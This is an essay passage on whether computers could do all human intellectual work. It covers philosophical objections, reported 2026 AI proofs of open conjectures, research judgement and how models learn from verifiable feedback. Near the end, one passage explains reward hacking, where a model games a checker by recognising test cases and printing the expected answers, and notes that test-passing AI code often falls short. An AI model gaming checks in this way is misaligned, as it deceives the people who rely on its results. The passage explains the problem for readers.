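Chalmers gives a different reply. Penrose thinks the brain uses physical quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and if he is right, engineers might build devices that use the same processes. Those devices would not be computers in the usual sense, so Penrose would be right that computers cannot do everything, but people could still end up doing none of the work.

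### Skill and understanding

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, began criticising AI in the 1960s, when most of its leading programs followed explicit rules. He would say that an experienced nurse sees what a situation requires without applying rules, because she has a body and years of practice. A program that works by rules must first decide which of countless facts are relevant. If it needs rules to decide that, it needs further rules to apply those rules.

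As Chalmers points out, Dreyfus accepted that the brain might still be a mechanical system of another sort, such as a neural network, the kind of system behind current AI models. A computer running a neural network follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but nobody has to write down rules for nursing. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, but his argument counts against one way of building AI, not against computers in general. If skill also requires a body, engineers can give a program cameras and limbs and let it practise.

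John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his thought experiment, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, he looks up which symbols to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man still understands no Chinese, though he follows the rulebook as a computer follows a program.

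Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle is right, and some say that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man does not. The dispute hardly affects how work could be divided between people and computers, because the thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are good. Chalmers deals with Searle's argument in the same way, by counting only what a system produces. A lack of understanding would matter if it made a program's answers worse, but that would be a claim about performance, which people could test.

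### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers cannot match people's performance either. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they claimed that machine learning could not be extended to human dialogue. They later wrote the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* and defended it against critics in a 2026 paper.

They accept that the mind is entirely physical. But they argue that a computer can run only what somebody can model mathematically, and that the human brain, like the world it deals with, is a complex system. Such a system keeps changing, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no stable set of possible states. They say mathematics can model such systems only partly and approximately, so no program can reproduce intelligent behaviour.

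The mathematical core of the argument is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler starts with £100, and each round multiplies the money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, a gain of 5 per cent a round, but three of the four results are losses. Over many rounds, almost every gambler loses about 5 per cent a round, because one win and one loss together multiply the money by 0.9.

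Machine learning assumes that the examples a model trains on come from the same distribution as the cases it is later used on. Landgrebe and Smith say that in a non-ergodic world this assumption never holds for intelligent behaviour, so doing well in training doesn't guarantee that a model will do well afterwards.

But people have no such guarantee either. Doctors trained before 2019 had never seen a case of Covid-19, and they still learned to treat it, though they made many mistakes. The lack of a guarantee does not imply failure, for people or for computers. Rapaport's main reply is similar. He says that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect model, although people don't predict the world perfectly. A self-driving car, for instance, has to be at least as safe as a human driver but doesn't need a mathematical proof of safety. Rapaport also says that Landgrebe and Smith show only that current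 mathematical methods fail, and that a book they cite as an authority on complex systems calls such systems algorithmic.

In reply to the emulation argument, Landgrebe and Smith say that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events and could not predict an open-ended world. This is true, but a human researcher has the same limits and can still discover a drug.

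They also dismiss AI's high test scores, because test questions often end up in the training data. For example, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the popular programming test SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. These findings are a good reason to distrust particular scores, although some of the flaws lowered scores by causing correct answers to be rejected. Leaked answers also cannot explain AI's proofs of mathematical statements that nobody had proved before.

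### New uses for things

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues that algorithms cannot improvise as people do. An engine block is made to drive a car, but people can also use it as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can list all its possible uses in advance, or deduce the next use from a known one. The paper argues that an algorithm can only deduce from categories fixed at the start, so it can recombine them but never find a truly new use. An algorithm also has no needs of its own, so nothing matters to it, and it cannot tell which features of an object are worth noticing.

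They apply this to a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. By moving about at random, the robot might find that the block is hard and has sharp corners. But it would not know that these facts were useful and that the block's ability to slide to the left was not. If the solution took several such steps, the robot could not tell whether it was getting closer.

The claim that no list can be complete is plausible, but it implies much less than they suggest. People can use the 26 fixed letters of the alphabet to describe uses of an engine block that nobody has thought of. A program with fixed basic operations can likewise produce descriptions that its programmers never foresaw, and then try them out. Neither a program nor a person needs a complete list to find one good idea. The robot can also start with a model trained on a large amount of human writing, which contains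 a great deal of information about what breaks coconuts.

Roli and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that a learning system's categories are already implicit in its algorithm and training data, and that its designers choose its goals. If so, people would still have to set the goals, but computers might still be able to do the rest of the work. They also write that AI "agents" lack the internal history from which a living thing acts. *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, an informal reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the numbers a language model learns in training are such a history, and that "internal history" seems to mean no more than memory.

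AI programs running on ordinary computers now prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. Some people who argue that certain problems are beyond computers give mathematics as an example, saying that mathematicians find proofs through insights no algorithm can have. But whether or not the programs have insights, mathematicians can get proofs from the programs without having the insights themselves.

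The conclusions are also narrower than the paper's subtitle, *Fundamental Limits on Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests. Roli and colleagues compare their result to Gödel's and say that true statements which don't fit number theory are very rare in practice. They say a formal model can always be extended to cover a behaviour it had missed, although the process never ends. They also limit their claim to AI based on ordinary algorithms, and leave open that engineers might build something more capable out of living cells. A later paper in the same tradition, *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argues that no algorithm can completely capture how living things judge what is relevant. But computers could take over the work without completely capturing how living things do this, as long as their judgement was at least as good as people's.

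### Learning to behave like a person

One recent objection comes with a mathematical proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She has perfect data on how people behave in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They also assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. She needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program that is slightly better than random guessing at picking something a person might do. They prove that even this is intractable, meaning that the time or data required becomes astronomical as situations become more complex.

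The proof uses a puzzle about yes-or-no questions. A player can look at as many questions and answers as they like, and knows that either some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The player has to work out which is true, and the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The player could run it on the questions and answers, then test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did noticeably better than a coin toss, the first possibility would be true, and otherwise the second. The player would have quickly solved a puzzle that has no quick solution, so Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist.

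Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems that seem human-like are "decoys", and that rigorous tests will keep exposing them. They say that matching human thought is possible in principle but not in practice. If they are right, no realistic increase in computing power would remove the practical barrier, so it is as permanent as a barrier in principle.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The puzzle may involve almost any pattern of questions and answers, including patterns designed to be impossible to learn, such as the output of a good encryption method. Dr Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists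 already knew. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that no fast method can learn.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with the labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof works just as well, and would mean that no computer can feasibly learn to label the photographs, but neural networks have done this since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

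Guerzhoy compares this to another NP-hard problem, SAT, in which the task is to set switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions. Nobody knows a fast method for every list, but a computer can solve the problem quickly if each condition involves only two switches. Showing that SAT is hard in general therefore doesn't show that a particular list is hard. Similarly, Van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. They would need to define "human-like" mathematically and rule out learning methods that happen to suit the structure of human behaviour, as some neural networks happen to suit photographs.

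Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is feasible. There is some evidence that it is, since every child does it, though evolution has prepared children's brains for the task. The theorem is also about imitating people, so even a corrected version would not show that computers can't find drugs or design power stations without imitating us.

### The record of predictions

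None of these objections identifies something useful that people can do and computers provably cannot. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how well experts have judged what is possible in the past, and they have often both overestimated and underestimated it.

| Who and when | Prediction | What has happened by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | Machines would handle every kind of problem the human mind handles, in a "visible future" | Gave no date, but it took far longer than he expected |
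| Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any work a man can do, within 20 years | Did not happen |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Not yet decided |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1996 | A "singularity", or runaway growth of machine intelligence, by 2021 | Did not happen, and he later withdrew the estimate |
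| Landgrebe and Smith, 2019 | Machine learning unable to cope with human dialogue | Chatbots hold long conversations on almost any subject |

Simon was one of the founders of AI and later won a Nobel prize in economics. Chalmers, who lists several of these forecasts, writes that the pioneers of new AI methods have repeatedly promised too much, and disappointment has followed. Many of the forecasts were not obviously unreasonable at the time, which is a reason to distrust similar forecasts now. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

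Predictions about which tasks would be hardest have also failed. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell thought in 1958 that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. Deep Blue succeeded at chess but could do nothing else. When a computer learns to do a task that seemed to need general intelligence, the task may never have needed it.

The many failed claims that machines will never do something don't show that such claims are always wrong. The record is biased because a claim is visibly refuted when a machine does the task, while a correct claim is never confirmed on any particular date. The claims of impossibility that have lasted, such as those about squaring the circle or building a perpetual-motion machine, rest on a mathematical proof or a well-tested law of physics, and no objection to AI has comparable support.

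The failure to find a barrier is stronger evidence that none exists if the search was likely to find one. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that before anyone looked, there was a 50 per cent chance that some barrier in principle exists. If six decades of work by critics had a 60 per cent chance of finding any such barrier, their failure lowers the chance that one exists to 0.2/0.7, or about 29 per cent. If their work had only a 10 per cent chance, the figure falls only to about 47 per cent. Their failure is therefore evidence against a barrier, but far from proof. The emulation and evolutionary arguments add support that does not depend on the search, because they give positive reasons to think that machines can do what brains do.

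None of this gives much information about timing. In 1965 Simon could have said just as truthfully that nobody knew of an obvious barrier, but twenty years later computers still could not do most of the work people did. Researchers trying to build such machines had run into difficulties that no theorem had predicted, such as giving a program common sense.

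## Original ideas and the choice of problems

Many people who accept that computers can match human reasoning still expect original ideas to come from people. Originality covers several abilities, and an old puzzle shows how they differ. In the eighteenth century, people in Königsberg wondered whether anyone could walk through the city and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. The mathematician Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who enters a part of the city by one bridge has to leave it by another, so any part with an odd number of bridges must be where the walk starts or ends. The walk was impossible because Königsberg had four such parts, and a walk has only one start and one end.

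Euler found a new method for solving a problem that other people had posed. The method ignores distances and considers only what connects to what. Euler misjudged how much the problem mattered, and wrote to the mayor of Danzig that the solution had little to do with mathematics. His method grew into graph theory, which engineers now use to plan deliveries and design computer networks.

Solving a given problem, finding a new method, posing a new problem and judging which problems matter are four different abilities, and computers might have some without the others. Mathematics is a good place to look for these abilities because a proof is either right or wrong. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, which also gives AI companies fast feedback for training their models.

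### Four results of 2026

If someone draws *n* points on a sheet of paper, how many pairs can be exactly one centimetre apart? A row of points spaced one centimetre apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős found grids that give slightly more. He conjectured that no arrangement could give many more, meaning that the largest possible number of pairs grows more slowly than *n*^(1 + δ) for any fixed δ above zero, however small.

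In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had given a collection of Erdős's problems to a general-purpose model, not one built for mathematics, to see whether it could contribute to research. The model produced the proof in a single attempt, and people then used another AI tool to improve the explanation. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by nine outside mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), contains a shorter version of the proof, which they had checked, and their opinions of it.

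The Jacobian conjecture, which took its current form in 1939, is about maps that move points using formulas built from addition and multiplication. The conjecture is that if such a map never folds or crushes the space around any point, another map of the same kind can undo it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three-dimensional space. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem to him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026).

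The map meets the condition, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Nothing can undo it, because that result could have come from any of the three points. Anyone can confirm this with a page of arithmetic, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

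On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026), it had tried an internal model on about 4,000 open problems, using roughly three hours of heavy computing on each. One result was a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations of the form *x* − *y* = *b*, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face. It states that finding numbers that satisfy just 1 per cent of the equations is NP-hard, even if some choice of numbers satisfies 99 per cent. This matters because it implies that, for many other problems, no fast method can find better approximate answers than the best known methods do. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, and mathematicians, including Khot, then spent weeks working out how it works.

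The last result concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each combines more than two billion billion products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. Mathematicians write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP.

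In November, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture about four hours apart, each with a computer-checkable version. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that staff helped with the presentation. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The report also mentions an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

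Computers can therefore solve some of the famous problems that people pose. The October release amounts to a success rate of about 9 per cent. That is low when somebody has to check the answers by hand, but remarkable for problems on which whole communities had spent years.

### Were the methods new?

The unit distance proof uses known tools on a problem where they were unexpected. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes, while the model fixed the set of primes and used an endless sequence of larger and larger number systems.

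Sawin explains that people had missed this because anyone who tries a different number system, but keeps it fixed, gets the same answer as Erdős, and so has little reason to keep changing it. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using ever larger systems, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts often fail.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, says that to make the discovery, a person would have needed a lot of time for the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith in other number systems and knowledge of a specialised part of number theory. Few people had all four. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had brought the nine mathematicians together to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's. But she adds that nobody had a reason to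 bring them together.

Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, suggests measuring a proof's originality by the hints an expert would need to work it out. The fewer and more predictable the hints, the less original the proof. A hint that amounts to ten yes-or-no answers picks out one possibility from about a thousand, so a patient expert could do without it by trying them all. For the unit distance problem, Gowers thinks the hints might be "look for a counterexample", "generalise the best known construction" and one about using a sequence of number systems, perhaps with a few more. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem would need a much longer list.

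Gowers had at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős right. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing to do. He was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things until one happened to work, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea.

Later results give less reason for that relief. The Jacobian result was also a counterexample, but brute force would probably not have found it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that with formulas of this size, 1,299 unwanted terms could appear in the calculation, and all of them must cancel. A typical formula of this kind has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Mathematicians have since found a geometric explanation that makes the example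 less surprising.

At least one of the proofs among the October and November results introduces something new. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, found in the AI's proof "a completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information so that a few random checks reveal errors. She called the paper horribly written, but thought there was a lot to learn from it. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said the work on VP ≠ VNP goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

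The claim that AI can only apply known methods is therefore no longer plausible. The models learned their mathematics from people, but that doesn't rule out originality, since human mathematicians learn that way too. It is less clear how often AI finds new methods. Companies publish their successes, and Wood notes that a single success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI withdrew one of its October results, on the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error.

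A new method may also be less useful if nobody understands it. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, compares a bare answer to a stone tablet that says cancer can be cured, when people want to learn how. Understanding the method matters if people will do the next piece of research, but it matters less if the next researcher is a computer that can use the method. AI can also help explain results. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help her understand the proof, it pieced together claims scattered throughout the paper.

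### Posing problems

People posed all four problems and decided long ago that they were important. Alon and colleagues include a comment by Daniel Litt on how different AI's approach is from human research. A mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best results by AI working alone have come from running models through whole lists of problems. Those lists contain a great deal of human work, because mathematicians have forgotten or ignored many questions for every one they remember.

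Computers can easily produce questions, and some programs have produced good ones. In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that compared measurements of many networks and proposed general rules. One proposed rule was that the average distance between two points in a connected network is at most the size of the largest set of points with no direct links among them. In a row of four points, for instance, the average distance is 5/3 and the largest such set has 2 points. Fan Chung proved the rule in 1988. Graffiti discarded proposals that added nothing to those it already had, but people decided which of the rest to work on.

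Computers have posed problems that mathematicians found worth solving, but none has yet posed one that shaped a field, as Valiant's and Khot's did. That could be because AI is bad at posing such problems or because few people have asked it to try. It also takes time to recognise an important question, and models that can do research-level mathematics are very new. Gowers guesses that AI will soon also be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

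In its May announcement, OpenAI wrote that people "choose the problems that matter" and decide what to pursue next. This accurately describes the unit distance project, but it isn't evidence that the arrangement has to continue. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its October release argued that mathematicians must remain free to formulate their own questions, which is a claim about what kind of science people should want.

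A problem can matter because people care about the answer, or because the answer would help solve other problems. Whether curing blindness matters more than curing deafness depends on what people care about, and it belongs with the question of who should set humanity's aims. Whether a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would settle dozens of other questions is a question of fact. A computer could learn to predict such facts by studying which past results turned out to be useful.

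### Research judgement

Researchers use this kind of prediction every day. Research judgement is skill at choosing which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, including which approaches to try within a single problem. In the unit distance project, the model spent most of its reasoning trying to refute a conjecture that nearly every expert believed. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, thinks this reflects some mixture of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions. We can't tell from one success how much each contributed, since a model that always looks for counterexamples will sometimes be right.

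*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, about whether AI could take over AI research. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

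Fifteen of them distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be the harder part for AI. Many called the missing ability "creativity", though the paper gives no number, and others called it "research taste". Two instead thought that AI could easily produce many ideas, and that the hard part was telling the good ones from the bad.

This is a small survey of opinions. The participants were not a random sample, only one author sorted most of their answers into themes, and the interviews took place before all the mathematical results described above. But there is a good argument for the two dissenters' view. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 ideas, of which only 10 are good, and a judge accepts or rejects each one.

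| How often the judge is right | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted | Good ideas as a share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

If ten of 10,000 ideas are good, a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time would leave a laboratory with about a thousand ideas to test, only nine of them good. Mathematicians can check finished proofs almost perfectly with a proof checker, so it matters little if a model makes thousands of bad attempts. In most other research, people have to spend time and money on each bad idea before they find out that it is bad.

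One participant, a PhD student, doubted that AI could learn to be such a judge. The student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, that even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot those few, and that models tend to learn what is typical of their data. The last point is weaker than it looks, because it describes a model that only imitates text. Further training can reward a model for getting results, even by unusual methods.

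Experiments suggest that some of this skill can be trained. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers and trained a model to predict which idea in each pair had scored better in tests. They trained it on about 6,000 pairs and tried it on 1,585 newer ones, published after the model's original training data ended. It chose correctly 77 per cent of the time. On a set of questions about language processing, it scored 64 per cent and human experts scored 49 per cent. Leading models without the special training also did no better than chance.

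The task was narrow. Both ideas in each pair had been good enough to appear in a paper, and the task was only to predict which would score higher on existing tests, not to judge whether those tests measured anything important. On unpublished ideas, the system was 64 per cent accurate. Still, the experts scored low enough that a computer doesn't need excellent judgement to match them at this task. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI also sometimes predicts better than experts which next step in a research project is worth taking.

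AI's own ideas have fared less well. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from an AI model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work. Reviewers had rated the AI's ideas higher before anyone tried them, but afterwards the ratings of those ideas fell much further than the experts' did, and the advantage disappeared. The ideas came from a 2024 model, but *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of work up to June 2026, also concludes that AI remains unreliable at producing truly new ideas and at scientific judgement.

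The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a reason to expect this weakness to last. In his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, and that nobody knows how to test for creativity. He expects AI to do more and more of the building while people decide where research should go. He also suggests that people refine their mental picture of a problem as they work on it, even overnight, which current models can't do. He describes these as hypotheses that need testing.

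His argument applies best to judgements that nobody ever checks. Other researchers eventually check most research ideas by using them or abandoning them. People learn judgement from this slow and noisy feedback, and computers could learn from centuries of it in the scientific record. The record might still contain too few great discoveries for computers to learn very good judgement from it.

### A computer in 1911

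Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would go beyond this short-term prediction. Researchers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. *The Free Press Journal* reported the proposal in October 2026.

The date is well chosen, because most of the ingredients existed by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had realised that a person in free fall feels no weight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) faster than Newton's theory predicts. But nobody had put these together, and Einstein needed four more years to do so, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. A version they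 published in 1913 accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds.

An AI that passed this test would have found a profound new theory that could not have been in its training data. That would be stronger evidence of originality than proving a theorem, because nobody in 1911 could have written down the exact statement to be proved. It would also show that AI can judge a theory without a proof checker, using clues such as Mercury's orbit.

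If the testers asked the AI for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity, they would have chosen the problem, which was part of Einstein's achievement. In a harder test, they would give the AI the physics journals and ask it what to work on. The AI should have to settle on one theory and say why, because if it offered a thousand and the testers picked out the right one, they would have supplied the judgement. The testers would also have to keep out every later hint, such as a modern introduction to an old book.

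Even if an AI passed the test fairly, that would be a single case, in a field where a few measurements and a lot of thought were enough. It would not show that AI can find the cause of Alzheimer's disease, where the decisive facts may not be in the existing literature, or that AI can decide which discoveries people need most.

A failure would be hard to interpret. There is far less text from before 1912 than companies use to train current models, so the AI might have had too little to learn from. Almost every physicist in 1911 would also have failed, though many of them did valuable research.

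## Long tasks and results that are hard to check

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives some support to Narayanan's view that AI improves fastest at work a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that progress recently sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. Many important problems involve such work. They take months or years to solve, and no program can judge whether a solution such as a peace treaty or a health policy is good.

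### Learning from verifiable feedback

Training on verifiable feedback needs a large set of problems and a checker, such as a proof checker or a program's test suite. In one common version, the procedure for each problem is this:

1. The model makes several attempts, say eight. They differ because the model picks each piece of text partly at random.
2. The checker gives an attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose two pass, so the average is 0.25.
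3. The training program subtracts the average from each result. The two successes get +0.75 each and the six failures get −0.25 each.
4. The program adjusts the model's numbers slightly, so that the text of the successful attempts becomes more likely and the text of the failures less likely.

Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to success, such as trying a simple case first or rereading a line of code, become more common. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy, or even know one.

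Proofs and programs suit this method because checking them is fast, takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But the model has to succeed occasionally. If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, all eight fail 99 per cent of the time. Developers therefore often start with easier problems and move on to harder ones as the model improves.

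Long tasks give less feedback for the same amount of compute. An attempt at a ten-hour task ends in a single pass or fail, just like an attempt at a ten-minute task, and a fail doesn't show which of several hundred steps went wrong.

The method fails if it takes years to find out whether an attempt worked. Suppose a model designs ways of teaching children to read, and the aim is to raise their earnings as adults. Schools could try a thousand designs at once, but the first round of results would take 20 years, and training takes many rounds.

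It also works badly when graders disagree. If 60 per cent of graders approve of a good answer and 40 per cent approve of a poor one, it takes about 50 verdicts on each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Collecting more verdicts reduces the effect of careless grading, but it can't resolve a disagreement about what makes an answer good.

A model may also learn to game the checker, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Even without gaming, poor work can pass a check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked at code changes by AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

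These weaknesses matter less if skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from November that suggest these skills carry over only partly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

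### Substitutes for a fast check

When no program can mark the answers, developers can use human graders, AI graders or simulations.

Human graders can judge almost anything, including whether an explanation is clear or a reply is kind. But they are slow and expensive, and they can reward only what they notice. A grader with ten minutes to read a 70-page proof will mostly judge whether it looks competent, so a model trained on those grades learns to write proofs that look competent. The problem gets worse as models attempt work that the graders couldn't do themselves.

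AI graders are fast and cheap, but they can badly misjudge work that is better than any used to calibrate them. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, describes an AI judge for freelance work such as floor plans and jewellery designs. The Center adjusted the judge until it accepted about as much of four older models' work as human evaluators did, roughly 3 per cent. It then tried the judge on work by two newer models.

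| Model | Work that people accepted | Work that the AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could show which of two models was better but not how good either was. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a realistic picture of it. It built a crude 3D model and made the picture separately with an image generator. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see this, but using professional software is among the things current agents do worst. Training a model against such a judge would make the problem worse, because it would reward whatever the judge overrates.

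Simulations replace slow real-world processes with a program. They work well when people know the underlying laws precisely, as in much of engineering. But a model trained in a simulation can learn to exploit its mistakes. If simulated citizens always obey instructions, a model will learn to rely on strict quarantine to end every epidemic, even though some real people would break it.

Developers can correct each substitute by occasionally comparing it with something more trustworthy, such as a panel of experts or a real outcome. The Center's judge needed correcting again as soon as better models appeared, so substitutes reduce the human work of grading but don't eliminate it.

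### The supply of training data

The human-written text that models first learn from is also limited. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate tasks, but experts may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a model that is better than they are.

Synthetic data (training material that AI models produce) has relaxed this limit in some fields. A model that trains on its own unchecked writing mostly learns to repeat what it already does, mistakes included. A checker adds information the model lacked. If a model solves one problem in ten, 10,000 attempts yield about 1,000 correct solutions, and the checker can pick them out without human help. Models trained on those solutions can then solve harder problems.

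The shortage of human text has become much less important in mathematics and programming. Chan and colleagues expect it to matter more in fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slower, noisier or more expensive. A model can generate any number of hypotheses in these fields, but somebody still has to find out which are true.

### Time horizons

METR measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

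METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

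The horizon at 80 per cent reliability is much shorter. METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent (quoted in tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong). These imply that *k* is about 0.8. The same curve would give about 9 minutes at 90 per cent and half a minute at 99 per cent, although METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

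*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data from early 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months.

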